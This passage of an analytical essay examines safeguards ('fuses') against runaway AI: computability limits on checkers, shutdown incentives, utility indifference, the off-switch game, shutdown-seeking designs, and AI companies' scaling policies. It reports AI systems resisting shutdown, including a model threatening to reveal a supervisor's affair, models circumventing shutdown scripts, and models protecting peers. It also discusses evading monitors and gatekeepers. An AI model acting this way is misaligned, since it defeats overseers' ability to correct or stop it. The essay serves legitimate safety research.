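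Fox also argues that Rice's theorem does not settle whether containment is decidable, because a machine might leak secrets through the way it computes rather than through its output. This objection is weaker because the HaltHarm proof does not use Rice's theorem, and Fox accepts the impossibility result when harm depends only on outputs.

### Running only what can be proved safe

The proof shows that no checker can sort every program correctly, but a cautious operator doesn't need such a checker. It can run the programs it has proved safe and refuse all others, including many harmless ones. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes designing AI this way from the start. Developers would build it from a finite set of operations they have already proved safe, and would require it always to stop after a finite number of steps.

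Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this reply. They objected that such proofs are available only for very restricted programs, such as those used in train scheduling, and that a machine for tackling epidemics, poverty and climate change could not work under those restrictions. That may be true, but it is a judgement about usefulness that they did not prove.

In Pérez-Acle's model, an AI assistant writes programs and a gatekeeper approves a program only on evidence that a machine can check. Any gatekeeper that never approves an unsafe program will also refuse some safe ones. One example is a program that opens the safe if the gatekeeper approves it and otherwise does nothing. The gatekeeper has to refuse this program, so it never opens the safe and is harmless. Crude rules also refuse a larger share of safe programs as programs grow. When Pérez-Acle checked every possible machine of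 a very small size, the simplest safe rule admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three internal states but only 47.3% of those with five. Some engineers already accept this limitation. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, rejects whatever it cannot prove safe.

Another option is to limit each program to a fixed number of steps. The gatekeeper can then run the program for that many steps in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and observe what it does. But no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. A program could run the gatekeeper's check on itself and then do the opposite of what the check predicted, so any early verdict would be wrong.

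Such programs are rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe, and a 128-step test caught every unsafe program whose status he could determine. This is reassuring about ordinary software, but much less so about a superintelligence trying to get past the gatekeeper, because it could write such programs deliberately.

One part of the mathematics favours fuses. Watching a program will eventually reveal any forbidden act it commits, although no amount of watching can show that it will never commit one. A fuse only needs the first kind of result. A finite record can show whether a training run has passed a fixed number of operations, so the halting problem is no obstacle. But detecting the harm itself would be too late, so a fuse has to rely on a proxy, and no theorem can guarantee that people have chosen the right one.

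### Checking a machine that changes itself

Computability also limits safeguards applied before an AI becomes superintelligent. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider an automatic gate that accepts or rejects each update an AI proposes to itself. They prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and nothing else. Their counterexample is an update that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Making the gate's decisions partly random doesn't help, and keeping its code secret only makes such an update harder to find.

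A fuse can work even if it rejects good updates, as long as it blocks all bad ones. A gate that accepts an update only with a proof of improvement meets this condition, though it misses infinitely many good updates. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a self-improving system with such a gate, the Gödel machine, in 2003. Missed improvements are a defect in a research tool, but they also slow self-improvement, which is the purpose of a fuse. However, a rival system with a laxer gate would improve faster.

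In practice developers use tests with time limits, and a program's score on such a test can rise while it loses abilities. Moser and colleagues describe a program that solves every task but is too slow for the test, so it scores zero. Each update makes it fast at one more task and unable to solve another. With ten tasks, five updates raise the score from zero to five while the number of tasks it can solve, given enough time, falls from ten to five. This happens without any attempt to fool the test. Occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit would expose the loss.

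Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that self-modification also defeats the approach of Melo and colleagues. He proves that even if people can check one finite machine, no algorithm can always tell whether its safety will survive the next change it makes to itself. A lasting safety certificate is therefore possible only for a system that has stopped changing. A second AI as supervisor doesn't solve the problem, because a supervisor able to audit a general intelligence would itself be one and need its own supervisor.

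This is a serious objection to certifying a system once and then letting it rewrite itself. It is less serious for a fuse that stops development after each version until people have checked it, because the system does not change during the check. But checking even one version may take impractically long, and checking every version would slow progress considerably.

People could also make the decision themselves. Moser and colleagues note that their theorems cover only fully automatic gates, not those that involve a person. Whether human judgement would be any better remains open, particularly for updates that people don't understand.

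### Yampolskiy's case

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has made the broadest case that people cannot control advanced AI. In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he objects that researchers are trying to solve the control problem although nobody has shown that it has a solution. He concludes that people can make AI safer but never completely safe, and that this isn't good enough when human survival is at stake.

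*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down an interview in which he compared permanent control to a perpetual motion machine. The main steps are these.

- An existential disaster allows no second chance, so control must never fail.
- Guaranteeing this would mean writing the most complex software ever made without a single bug, and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more.
- Nobody has ever done that with complex software. Formal verification never reaches certainty, least of all for a system that modifies itself and can store parts of its code elsewhere.
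- Therefore nobody can guarantee permanent safety.

The weakest step is the claim that safety requires software without bugs, since most bugs are harmless and a second safeguard can catch some of the others. Even if the conclusion is true, it rules out only a guarantee of safety. With a 1% risk of disaster every year, humanity has a 37% chance of avoiding disaster for a century. With a 0.1% risk, the chance is 90%. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total risk never reaches 2%. Yampolskiy would reject all these odds, but people have to choose between imperfect options, and some are much safer than others.

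Yampolskiy's comparison with perpetual motion also suggests more than he has shown. A law of physics rules out every perpetual motion machine, but the computability results rule out only a checker that works for every program. In another version of the paper, *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy notes that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result "only for arbitrary programs". He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, who objects that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design. A single counterexample would refute that claim, but nobody has produced one.

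Yampolskiy studies the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because anyone who could control that could also control easier cases. But being unable to control it would not mean that easier cases are uncontrollable too. He notes that people can fully verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe, and he leaves the cases in between for future work. A fuse is meant to keep AI within those intermediate cases.

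He regards shut-off mechanisms and tripwires as temporary measures at best, but temporary measures can still be useful. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) listed regulation and confinement among the most promising responses for the medium term. If the control problem has a solution, a fuse gives people time to find it. If it doesn't, nobody could ever safely reset the fuse, and people would have to maintain a ceiling forever. Yampolskiy's doubts about permanent safety would then apply to the ceiling as well.

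### The doomed climber

Most critics say that safeguards will fail. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safeguards may make matters worse by working for a while. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk when she is four feet off the ground. The chalk would help her climb higher without preventing the fall, so it would be kinder to refuse. Similarly, they argue, safeguards may let AI become more powerful before they fail, which would make the failure more harmful.

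1. An AI failure will certainly happen. By a failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.
5. Therefore people should not provide safety measures.

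They don't extend this to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, which does not make the instruments more dangerous over time.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. One comes from optimists, who hope that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. The philosophers answer that safety depends on fallible people and devices, and that the last step to near-perfection is the hardest. If AI helps with safety, they expect the balance between safety and danger to fluctuate, so a single bad period could be enough to cause disaster.

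Others, whom Cappelen and colleagues call holists, look beyond the first failure. They argue that humanity might learn from a serious accident, or that the benefits of AI might outweigh even a final catastrophe. They also argue that if catastrophe is coming anyway, people might as well prevent smaller disasters first. Cappelen and colleagues think that people would learn too slowly and that the benefits are too speculative to rely on. They add that AI that seems safe attracts more funding, which could bring the catastrophe sooner.

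The remaining reply is to soften the fall. They object that undoing damage is usually harder than causing it. But they concede that handles fixed to the cliff would make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab as she fell, so handles might be a good idea even if she climbs higher because of them.

The argument depends heavily on failure being certain. Suppose the power of AI doubles every year, and a safety measure delays the first failure from year two to year five. AI is then eight times as powerful when it fails. Assuming damage is proportional to power, the measure is still worthwhile if it cuts the chance of any failure from certainty to less than one in eight. That is demanding, but the philosophers don't prove it is impossible. They reply that the possible damage may have no limit, in which case safety would have to come arbitrarily close to perfect. They admit that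 if there is a worst possible outcome, the argument applies only until AI is powerful enough to cause it, because after that, delaying a failure no longer makes it worse.

The argument is mostly aimed at measures that help developers keep making AI more powerful. A fuse can stop or slow that growth. If it stretched the doubling time from one year to two and a half, AI in year five would be only as powerful as it would otherwise have been in year two, so delaying a failure from year two to year five would not make it more severe. A fixed ceiling on AI's power would work even better for as long as it held. Cappelen and colleagues themselves mention restrictions on hardware and bans on some kinds of AI research as possible consequences of their argument.

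A badly designed fuse could increase the danger by reassuring investors and the public enough to speed up work below the limit, or by preventing the small accidents that would have persuaded people to stop. A temporary halt could also create an overhang, in which unused means of progress accumulate and allow a sudden jump when the halt ends.

### Tools and institutions

Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, dispute an assumption often made in the case for an explosion, that a single brilliant mind like Vinge's prisoner is what matters most. They distinguish intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from techne, a broader ability to solve problems with aids such as tools. Human techne has improved enormously over historical time, though human intelligence has changed little. Techne also varies more from person to person. They infer that if machines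 overtook people in techne, the transition would probably be prolonged, presumably because machines would have to pass through a wide range of human ability. Human organisations could then control AI, they argue, and research should concentrate on how to do so instead of assuming that it is impossible.

Their historical account is persuasive, but it doesn't show that machines would have to acquire techne as slowly as people did. Many of the tools that people built over centuries are now software or written knowledge, which an AI can use almost at once. AI also wouldn't have to work as a single mind. The 20 million AI researchers in the estimate by Chan and colleagues would be more like an institution, with many copies that could divide up the work. The argument for a slow transition is therefore weakest for AI research.

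However, even a fast software explosion would need chips, electricity and money, all of which organisations now control. They could cut off the supply without being smarter than the machine, as long as they acted before it could obtain its own. But these organisations are competing with one another for the advantages Vinge described, so they may not choose to do it.

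## Shutdown mechanisms built into the machine

People could build the fuse into the AI itself, so that it trips without a human decision, rather than rely on suppliers to cut off chips and electricity. But a capable machine may have a reason to disable its own fuse.

### The incentive to avoid being switched off

A machine told to fetch coffee can't do so if somebody switches it off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses this example to argue that a sufficiently intelligent machine with almost any definite goal has a reason to disable its off switch, even if it has no fear of death. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 points and there is a 5% chance that somebody will stop the machine first. Leaving the switch alone then has an expected value of 9.5 points, so a machine whose only goal is the task will disable the switch if doing so loses it less than 0.5 points.

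The same reasoning applies to changing a machine's goal. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Corrigibility* (2015) that a machine may understand that its programmers intended a different goal and still have a reason to resist the correction, because it judges the correction by its current goal.

A fuse that trips when general capability gets too high may trip too late. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that by the time people recognise the danger, the machine may already be able to prevent its own shutdown. The skills it would need, such as planning, hacking and persuasion, are among those the fuse is supposed to limit. A much lower limit would help if tests can detect these skills early enough.

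There is still dispute over how general the incentive to resist shutdown is. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a machine may have several goals, and that some of them, such as respecting people's wishes, may count against resisting. Thorstad also argues that in the cases that matter most, carrying on would cause a catastrophe, which would ruin many goals too. This second point doesn't apply to a machine whose goals don't depend on people, but the first is a fair criticism of arguments that treat goals as if developers picked them at random.

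Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar made a formal argument of roughly that kind. They assumed that training determines what a machine does only in the situations it encountered during training, and that every goal consistent with the training is equally likely. For any goal that favours shutdown in a new situation, swapping two of its rewards produces an equally likely goal that doesn't, provided the machine gives enough weight to future rewards. If there are many such swaps, only a small minority of goals favour shutdown. Thorstad replies that models generalise from experience, and one that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake. That is a good reason to reject the assumption that the goals are equally likely, but it doesn't show that obedience learned in ordinary situations will survive in a much more capable system, where a fuse would be needed.

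### A planted superstition

A 2010 post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, proposed a fuse that exploits the AI's own planning. In its example, somebody carelessly tells a self-improving AI to maximise the number of people alive in a million years. The AI decides that the best plan is to store some human DNA, exterminate humanity, gather resources for 999,000 years and then grow new people. Rules against this are hard to write because "kill", "human" and "freedom" are hard to define, so the post suggested making extermination look easy to the AI.

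1. The builders give the AI a false belief, that putting five volts on a certain red wire will turn chosen stretches of human DNA into fluorine and do nothing else.
2. They set the probability of this belief to exactly 1. Under the standard rule for updating beliefs, no evidence can then lower it.
3. They secretly connect the wire to something that will burn fiercely near the AI's computing core.
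4. If the AI ever decides that killing everyone would be useful, it uses the wire and destroys itself.

The belief mentions only DNA, fluorine and voltage, so nobody has to define friendliness. The author called this deliberately injecting superstition into the machine.

A real wire would be useless if the AI had dismantled it or copied itself to computers around the world, so the proposal uses software instead. The AI would have a command that it believed would kill a chosen percentage of humanity. For lesser offences the command would do nothing, and the AI would keep retrying because it could never learn that the command didn't work. To disable the AI completely, the builders would add a second false belief, that another command generates an enormous amount of utility (the quantity the AI maximises). Presumably the AI would then do nothing but run that command.

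The author conceded that the fuse would not react to deaths that were only side effects, and that a self-improving AI might delete the dummy command as useless code. Commenters added several objections.

- The AI may never want people dead. An AI that makes paperclips might use human bodies as raw material, and fluorine is no good for paperclips.
- It could also choose a plan the fuse doesn't cover, such as killing everyone but one person.
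- A friendly AI would see the wire as a terrible threat to humanity. It might spend enormous resources guarding it, and worry about a meteor mainly because the impact could crack the bunker around the wire.
- An AI curious about physics would never get its theories to fit. It might infer that the laws of nature are different near the wire, try to exploit this, and set off the fuse by accident.
- If people had uploaded their minds to computers, destroying DNA would no longer seem to kill anyone. A well-meaning AI that needed fluorine might then destroy itself and everyone it was hosting.
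- The proposal is on a public website, where the AI could read it.

The objection about side effects is probably the most damaging, because the usual worry about AI is that it will pursue some other goal at people's expense. The proposal also assumes a machine with an explicit list of beliefs and probabilities that its builders can edit, which today's language models don't have. These models also learn from huge amounts of internet text, which makes the last objection more serious than it was in 2010.

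### Utility indifference

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) proposed changing what the machine values while leaving its beliefs alone. He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A very intelligent AI would take control of the explosives or the person. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as not being blown up, it would have no reason to do so, since any extra step makes a plan more likely to fail.

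To achieve this, Armstrong linked the explosives to a random event, such as a quantum measurement. For every possible history up to the event, the builders adjust the machine's utility function so that its expected utility is the same whichever way the event turns out. They need to be able to edit the utility function, but they don't have to understand it or define betrayal.

Soares and colleagues tested a version of this idea against a broader standard they called corrigibility. A corrigible AI tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and makes sure people can still correct it as it changes. They then studied a small part of the problem, an AI with a shutdown button, and listed five requirements.

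1. The AI shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds other AIs only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

Simply rewarding shutdown doesn't work. If the reward is too small, the AI gains by protecting the button from people, and if it is too large, the AI gains by getting people to press it, perhaps by doing something harmful. Indifference balances the two. Let *U*_N be the utility function for normal work and *U*_S the one for shutting down. After an action *a*, the AI receives *U*_N if nobody presses the button and *U*_S + *f*(*a*) if somebody does, where

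*f*(*a*) = E[*U*_N | no press, *a*] − E[*U*_S | press, *a*]

and E means the expected value. The first term compensates the AI for the work it loses, and the second cancels whatever it expects to gain from shutting down. The total is the same in both cases, so the AI won't pay anything to change the chance of a press.

However, an AI with this utility function plans exactly as if the button will never be pressed. Indifference has much the same effect as an unfounded belief that the button won't be pressed, and it causes two problems.

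In one, the AI gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. Suppose the AI can build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The AI considers only cases in which the button isn't pressed, and with the arm built, the coin lands heads in all of them, so building the arm appears to be worth 10. In general, such an AI has an incentive to arrange its own shutdown whenever it gets bad news. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this.

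Soares and colleagues were less hopeful about the other problem, which concerns machines that the AI builds. Suppose it writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. The AI won't do the little extra work needed to make the machinery stop when somebody presses the button, however dangerous the machinery might be after the AI shuts down, because *f* compensates it for the harm. During recursive self-improvement, an indifferent AI could therefore shut down when told to and leave behind a successor that doesn't. Armstrong had already warned that maintaining indifference in a self-improving AI would need great care. In 2015, Soares and colleagues concluded that no known design met all five requirements.

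A more recent approach trains agents to have no preference between futures of different lengths. It responds to a proof by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that, under several assumptions about rational choice, an agent will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to get without the press. Thornley and colleagues tested the approach in small grid games where agents collect coins. The trained agents chose almost randomly between short and long games, and played almost optimally at each length.

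Thorstad objects that neutral agents can perform worse than ordinary ones. In one example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent learns to press it and collects both coins, while a perfectly neutral agent does so only half the time. The loss can be made arbitrarily large by adding coins that the agent can reach only in the longer game. Somebody afraid of an intelligence explosion might accept that loss, but a company competing with less cautious rivals probably wouldn't.

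### The off-switch game

Thornley's theorem leaves out what a machine could learn from the person at the switch. If someone who knows what people want tries to stop the machine, that is evidence that it is making a mistake. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this idea. A robot's goal is to maximise a person's utility, but it doesn't know exactly what that utility is. It can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of zero, or propose the action and let the person decide.

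Suppose the robot thinks its action has a 90% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 10% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. If the person always decides correctly, letting the person decide is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the person stops every bad action. The robot therefore gains 2 on average by leaving its off switch alone.

People make mistakes, though. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *p*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

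0.9 × 10 × (1 − *p*) − 0.1 × 20 × *p* = 9 − 11*p*

This is more than 7 only if *p* is below 2/11, or about 18%. If the person is less reliable than that, the robot does better by ignoring the switch, even though it is trying to help. The limit also depends on how sure the robot is.

| Chance that the action is good | Best result without asking | Result of deferring | Deferring wins if errors are below |
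|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 (switch off) | 5 − 15*p* | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11*p* | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*p* | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10*p* | Never |

A robot that is certain its action is worth +10 gains nothing by deferring even to a person who never errs, and loses by deferring to anyone else. Refusing to defer would be reasonable if its certainty were justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not have a big red off switch within the toddler's reach. But a badly designed machine can be certain and wrong. Even a well-designed one will become surer about people's preferences as it learns, so its reason to defer will weaken as it becomes more capable.

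Designers could artificially keep the robot uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerated uncertainty makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also assumed that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot that could learn the same thing elsewhere might disable the switch, investigate, and decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on both where the machine gets its information and how well its confidence matches the facts.

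The robot must also understand the person correctly. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for its owner, Alice. The assistant estimates that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5. A 1.2% chance of mishearing her answer, whether it is yes or no, would cancel that advantage.

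Neth also questions whether a machine would always value learning. The claim that it would rests on Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a rational decision-maker expect to do worse. The theorem assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid information that could mislead it. Perfect updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a realistic machine can't be certain of doing it.

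Even when a person and a machine are both perfectly rational, they may do better if the machine doesn't always ask permission. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the AI knows which version its code was written for. If the AI always asked, the person would have to answer without knowing whether the code was suitable, so the best joint strategy lets the AI run some code without permission. This is a reason to give the person who controls a fuse the same information as the machine.

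Soares and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that uncertainty about a goal doesn't help if the goal is wrong. Suppose programmers tell an AI to maximise people's inner satisfaction, expecting to correct it by saying when they are dissatisfied. The AI would have a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist being stopped from drugging people. The off-switch game assumes that the machine is trying to serve the person's real preferences, and getting it to do that is a large part of the problem.

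### Making shutdown the goal

The designs so far try to remove or outweigh a machine's reason to resist shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, suggest making shutdown an AI's only final goal. People would block the AI from shutting down until it had done useful work. The goal would also act as a tripwire for dangerous abilities. For example, people worried about hacking could lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open without their help. A weaker AI would have to work for access, while an AI that learned to hack would open the safe and turn itself off.

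Conitzer develops this into what he calls a shutdown safety valve. The AI's primary goal is to be shut down, and if it can't achieve that, its secondary goal is to be helpful. It runs inside two nested sandboxes, with the shutdown button between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak, so that an AI with any worrying ability can break out of it and reach the button.

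Each dangerous ability needs its own way for the AI to shut itself down. To catch an AI that gains unrestricted access to the internet, for example, the designers could set up a web page that shuts the AI down as soon as anyone visits it, and tell the AI the address. To catch an AI that could manipulate people, they could let it shut itself down by solving puzzles about what other people are thinking, which should be easier than manipulating someone in practice. A fuse triggered by capability usually has to work before the machine can disable it, but here the machine has a reason to trigger the fuse as soon as it can.

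Conitzer gives four conditions under which nobody would ever create a dangerous AI. For every dangerous level of ability, there must be a lower level at which all four hold.

- Any AI at or above the lower level can break out of the inner sandbox.
- Developers try an AI between the two levels, and finish evaluating it before they try anything stronger.
- That AI immediately breaks out and presses the button.
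- People then immediately stop creating stronger AI.

The conclusion follows easily from the conditions, and Conitzer says the exercise is meant to show how much the argument assumes. The first condition requires designers to anticipate every dangerous ability. The second rules out large jumps between models, but in an intelligence explosion developers could easily skip the range in which the valve works. The fourth concerns what people do after a shutdown. A company could strengthen the inner sandbox and start again, repeating this until the AI was dangerous. Someone outside the machine therefore still needs to control the valve's reset.

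The third condition depends on the AI pursuing its goal in the intended way, and Conitzer lists many ways it might not. It could destroy the world to shut itself down, or first create other AIs to make sure it stays off. It might delay shutting down to finish its secondary task because it learned in training to complete every instruction. It might help similar AIs to shut down first, reasoning that they would then probably do the same for it. If the valve worked for years, people could come to depend on the AI before it solved the last puzzle and switched itself off.

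An AI that wants to be shut down might also misbehave to make people do it. Goldstein and Robinson imagine one that makes disturbing pictures of animals instead of the cute ones it is supposed to make. They suggest punishing this with a slow shutdown, which leaves the AI running with too little computing power to cause trouble, and then redesigning its surroundings. This might work if the first attempts at manipulation are mild, but a more capable AI could start with a serious threat. They accept that the AI might resist having its shutdown goal removed, and that training might accidentally give it a different goal, such as pressing the button without turning off.

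These problems are serious, but the valve is easier to train than indifference. Developers can reward an AI for shutting down, whereas nobody knows how to train the exact balance that indifference requires. Conitzer presents the valve as an addition to other safety measures, which is the most sensible way to use it.

### How models have responded to shutdown

Tests in 2025 and 2026 found that some models interfere with shutdown in some situations, and that their behavior depends heavily on how their instructions are worded. In an experiment Anthropic reported in 2025, Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

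Thorstad describes a more systematic test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown lowered the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over all other instructions reduced its rate to 2%.

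A team at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance to shutdown in three leading models by making the instructions even clearer. The resistance did not return when the team told the models that a more capable system would replace them. This suggests that the models were mostly trying to finish the maths rather than to survive. Thorstad adds that continuing the maths would have done no significant harm, so the test provides little evidence of what models would do in a catastrophe.

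A shutdown script fails as a fuse if a model disables it, even if the model does so only to finish a task. Russell's argument assumes only that the machine has a task to finish. It is encouraging that clear instructions worked so well. But a fuse also has to work in situations that nobody anticipated when writing the instructions, and newer models have since replaced the ones in these tests.

*The Veto Variable* argues that a machine with a settled goal will treat human override as undesirable. It accepts that training models to defer could prevent this, unless the effects of the training fail to carry over to unfamiliar conditions.

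Models may also protect one another. Fortune (2026) reports a University of California study of "peer preservation", in which models acted to keep other models from being shut down. The researchers suggested that the models might be averse to harming other agents, or might be imitating human behaviour in their training data. Either would be a problem for a fuse that relies on one AI to monitor another and switch it off.

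How people intervene may also affect whether a machine resists. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) simulated simple learning agents that could each switch off a supervisor. When the supervisor intervened by stopping the agent and the agent's own task had a high reward, agents in all five runs of each version often learned to switch the supervisor off. They almost never did so when the supervisor corrected them instead. In the version with stops, preventing agents from switching off the supervisor required a reward for caring about the supervisor that was at least 82% of the reward for the agent's own task. These agents were far simpler than a language model, but the result suggests that a machine may have less reason to resist a fuse that redirects its work than one that ends it.

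## Tripwires that act on measured capability or risk

A fuse can also be a test that people run on an AI system, rather than a part of the system. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called such tests tripwires. Developers check the system at intervals, possibly without the system detecting this, and shut it down if they find signs of danger. They could give it a network port that appears to lead to the internet but shuts the system down when used. They could also measure its abilities and stop it after an unexpected jump, or search its internal workings for signs of deception.

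Bostrom thought tripwires were most useful during development, because a full superintelligence might get around any test people could devise. He also pointed out that a tripwire achieves nothing if the developers switch the system back on, perhaps after a token change meant to stop the tripwire from triggering again.

AI companies have since adopted policies based on the ability tripwire. Usually, a company promises that if a model can do X, the company will first do Y. Anthropic published its first such policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The most important X for an intelligence explosion is automating AI research.

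### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, gives two ways to reach the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is the "dramatic acceleration" described earlier, in which the pace of progress doubles, plausibly because of AI.

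The doubling is more demanding than it may sound. Suppose progress normally multiplies effective computing power by 9 in a year, with a factor of 3 from more computing and 3 from better algorithms. At double the pace, a year's progress would multiply it by 81. Making researchers twice as productive might not achieve this, since twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

Anthropic has revised the threshold several times. According to its log of changes, in March 2025 it split the threshold into two steps, the automation of entry-level AI research and a dramatic acceleration. By February 2026 it found the lower step increasingly difficult to rule out. It decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached that step, but it admitted that the assessment was more subjective than it would like and published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks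 later it replaced the whole policy. The current policy gives less warning because it has no lower step for AI research, although Anthropic says in it that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in its share prospectus that it had met the threshold, basing the decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its latest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this prospectus with two earlier versions. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and on 2 November it added that this had already happened.

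It makes sense for a forecast to trigger a tripwire, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. In the growth model with *r* = 1.5, the pace goes from double to tenfold in eight months. But outsiders need to see a forecast to check it. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing the company's forecasts for future models, and the prospectus doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

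Meeting the threshold does not stop anything either. Anthropic plans ambitious research on security, a complete log of its critical AI development work, and AI that searches the log for threats from employees or other AI systems. It also plans more thorough tests of its models' behaviour and of the safeguards against misuse, with an outside review of the published results. These precautions are useful, but they serve more to detect problems than to halt development, as a fuse would.

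### What is left of the promise to pause

The first version of the policy was closer to a real fuse. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also covered cases where a model already needed safeguards that weren't ready, and the company promised to act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level.

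Version 3.0 ended the general promise. Anthropic presented the new version in February 2026 as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it won't commit to following those recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic is essentially applying Vinge's argument about bans to its own promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

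Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, so although it is right that a pause by one company gains little time when rivals are close behind, a promise to pause does little good unless it holds when pausing is hard. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The company can replace the fuse that is supposed to restrain it. Its chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose any changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the board's members.

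Anthropic still makes a narrower promise, which applies if it has, or will imminently have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then require a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed. The announcement of 10 November may well satisfy the first condition. The second looks impossible to meet while OpenAI and Google are so close. The promise therefore applies only when Anthropic has a clear lead, and so gives up the least by pausing.

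Anthropic also says that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, as it would be without a policy. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes slightly further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He does not specify a measurement or limit that would trigger the stop.

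The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development goes ahead. They inform the board and the Trust, but need their approval only if the case for continuing relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI is dangerous anyway. This exception is sensible because competition makes that argument the most tempting excuse to continue, so it should get a second opinion.

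### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* keeps a more explicit commitment to halt. It sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, and OpenAI must then meet a higher security standard. The "Critical" level is fully automated AI research. Signs of it would be an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, or models improving by a full generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At that level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

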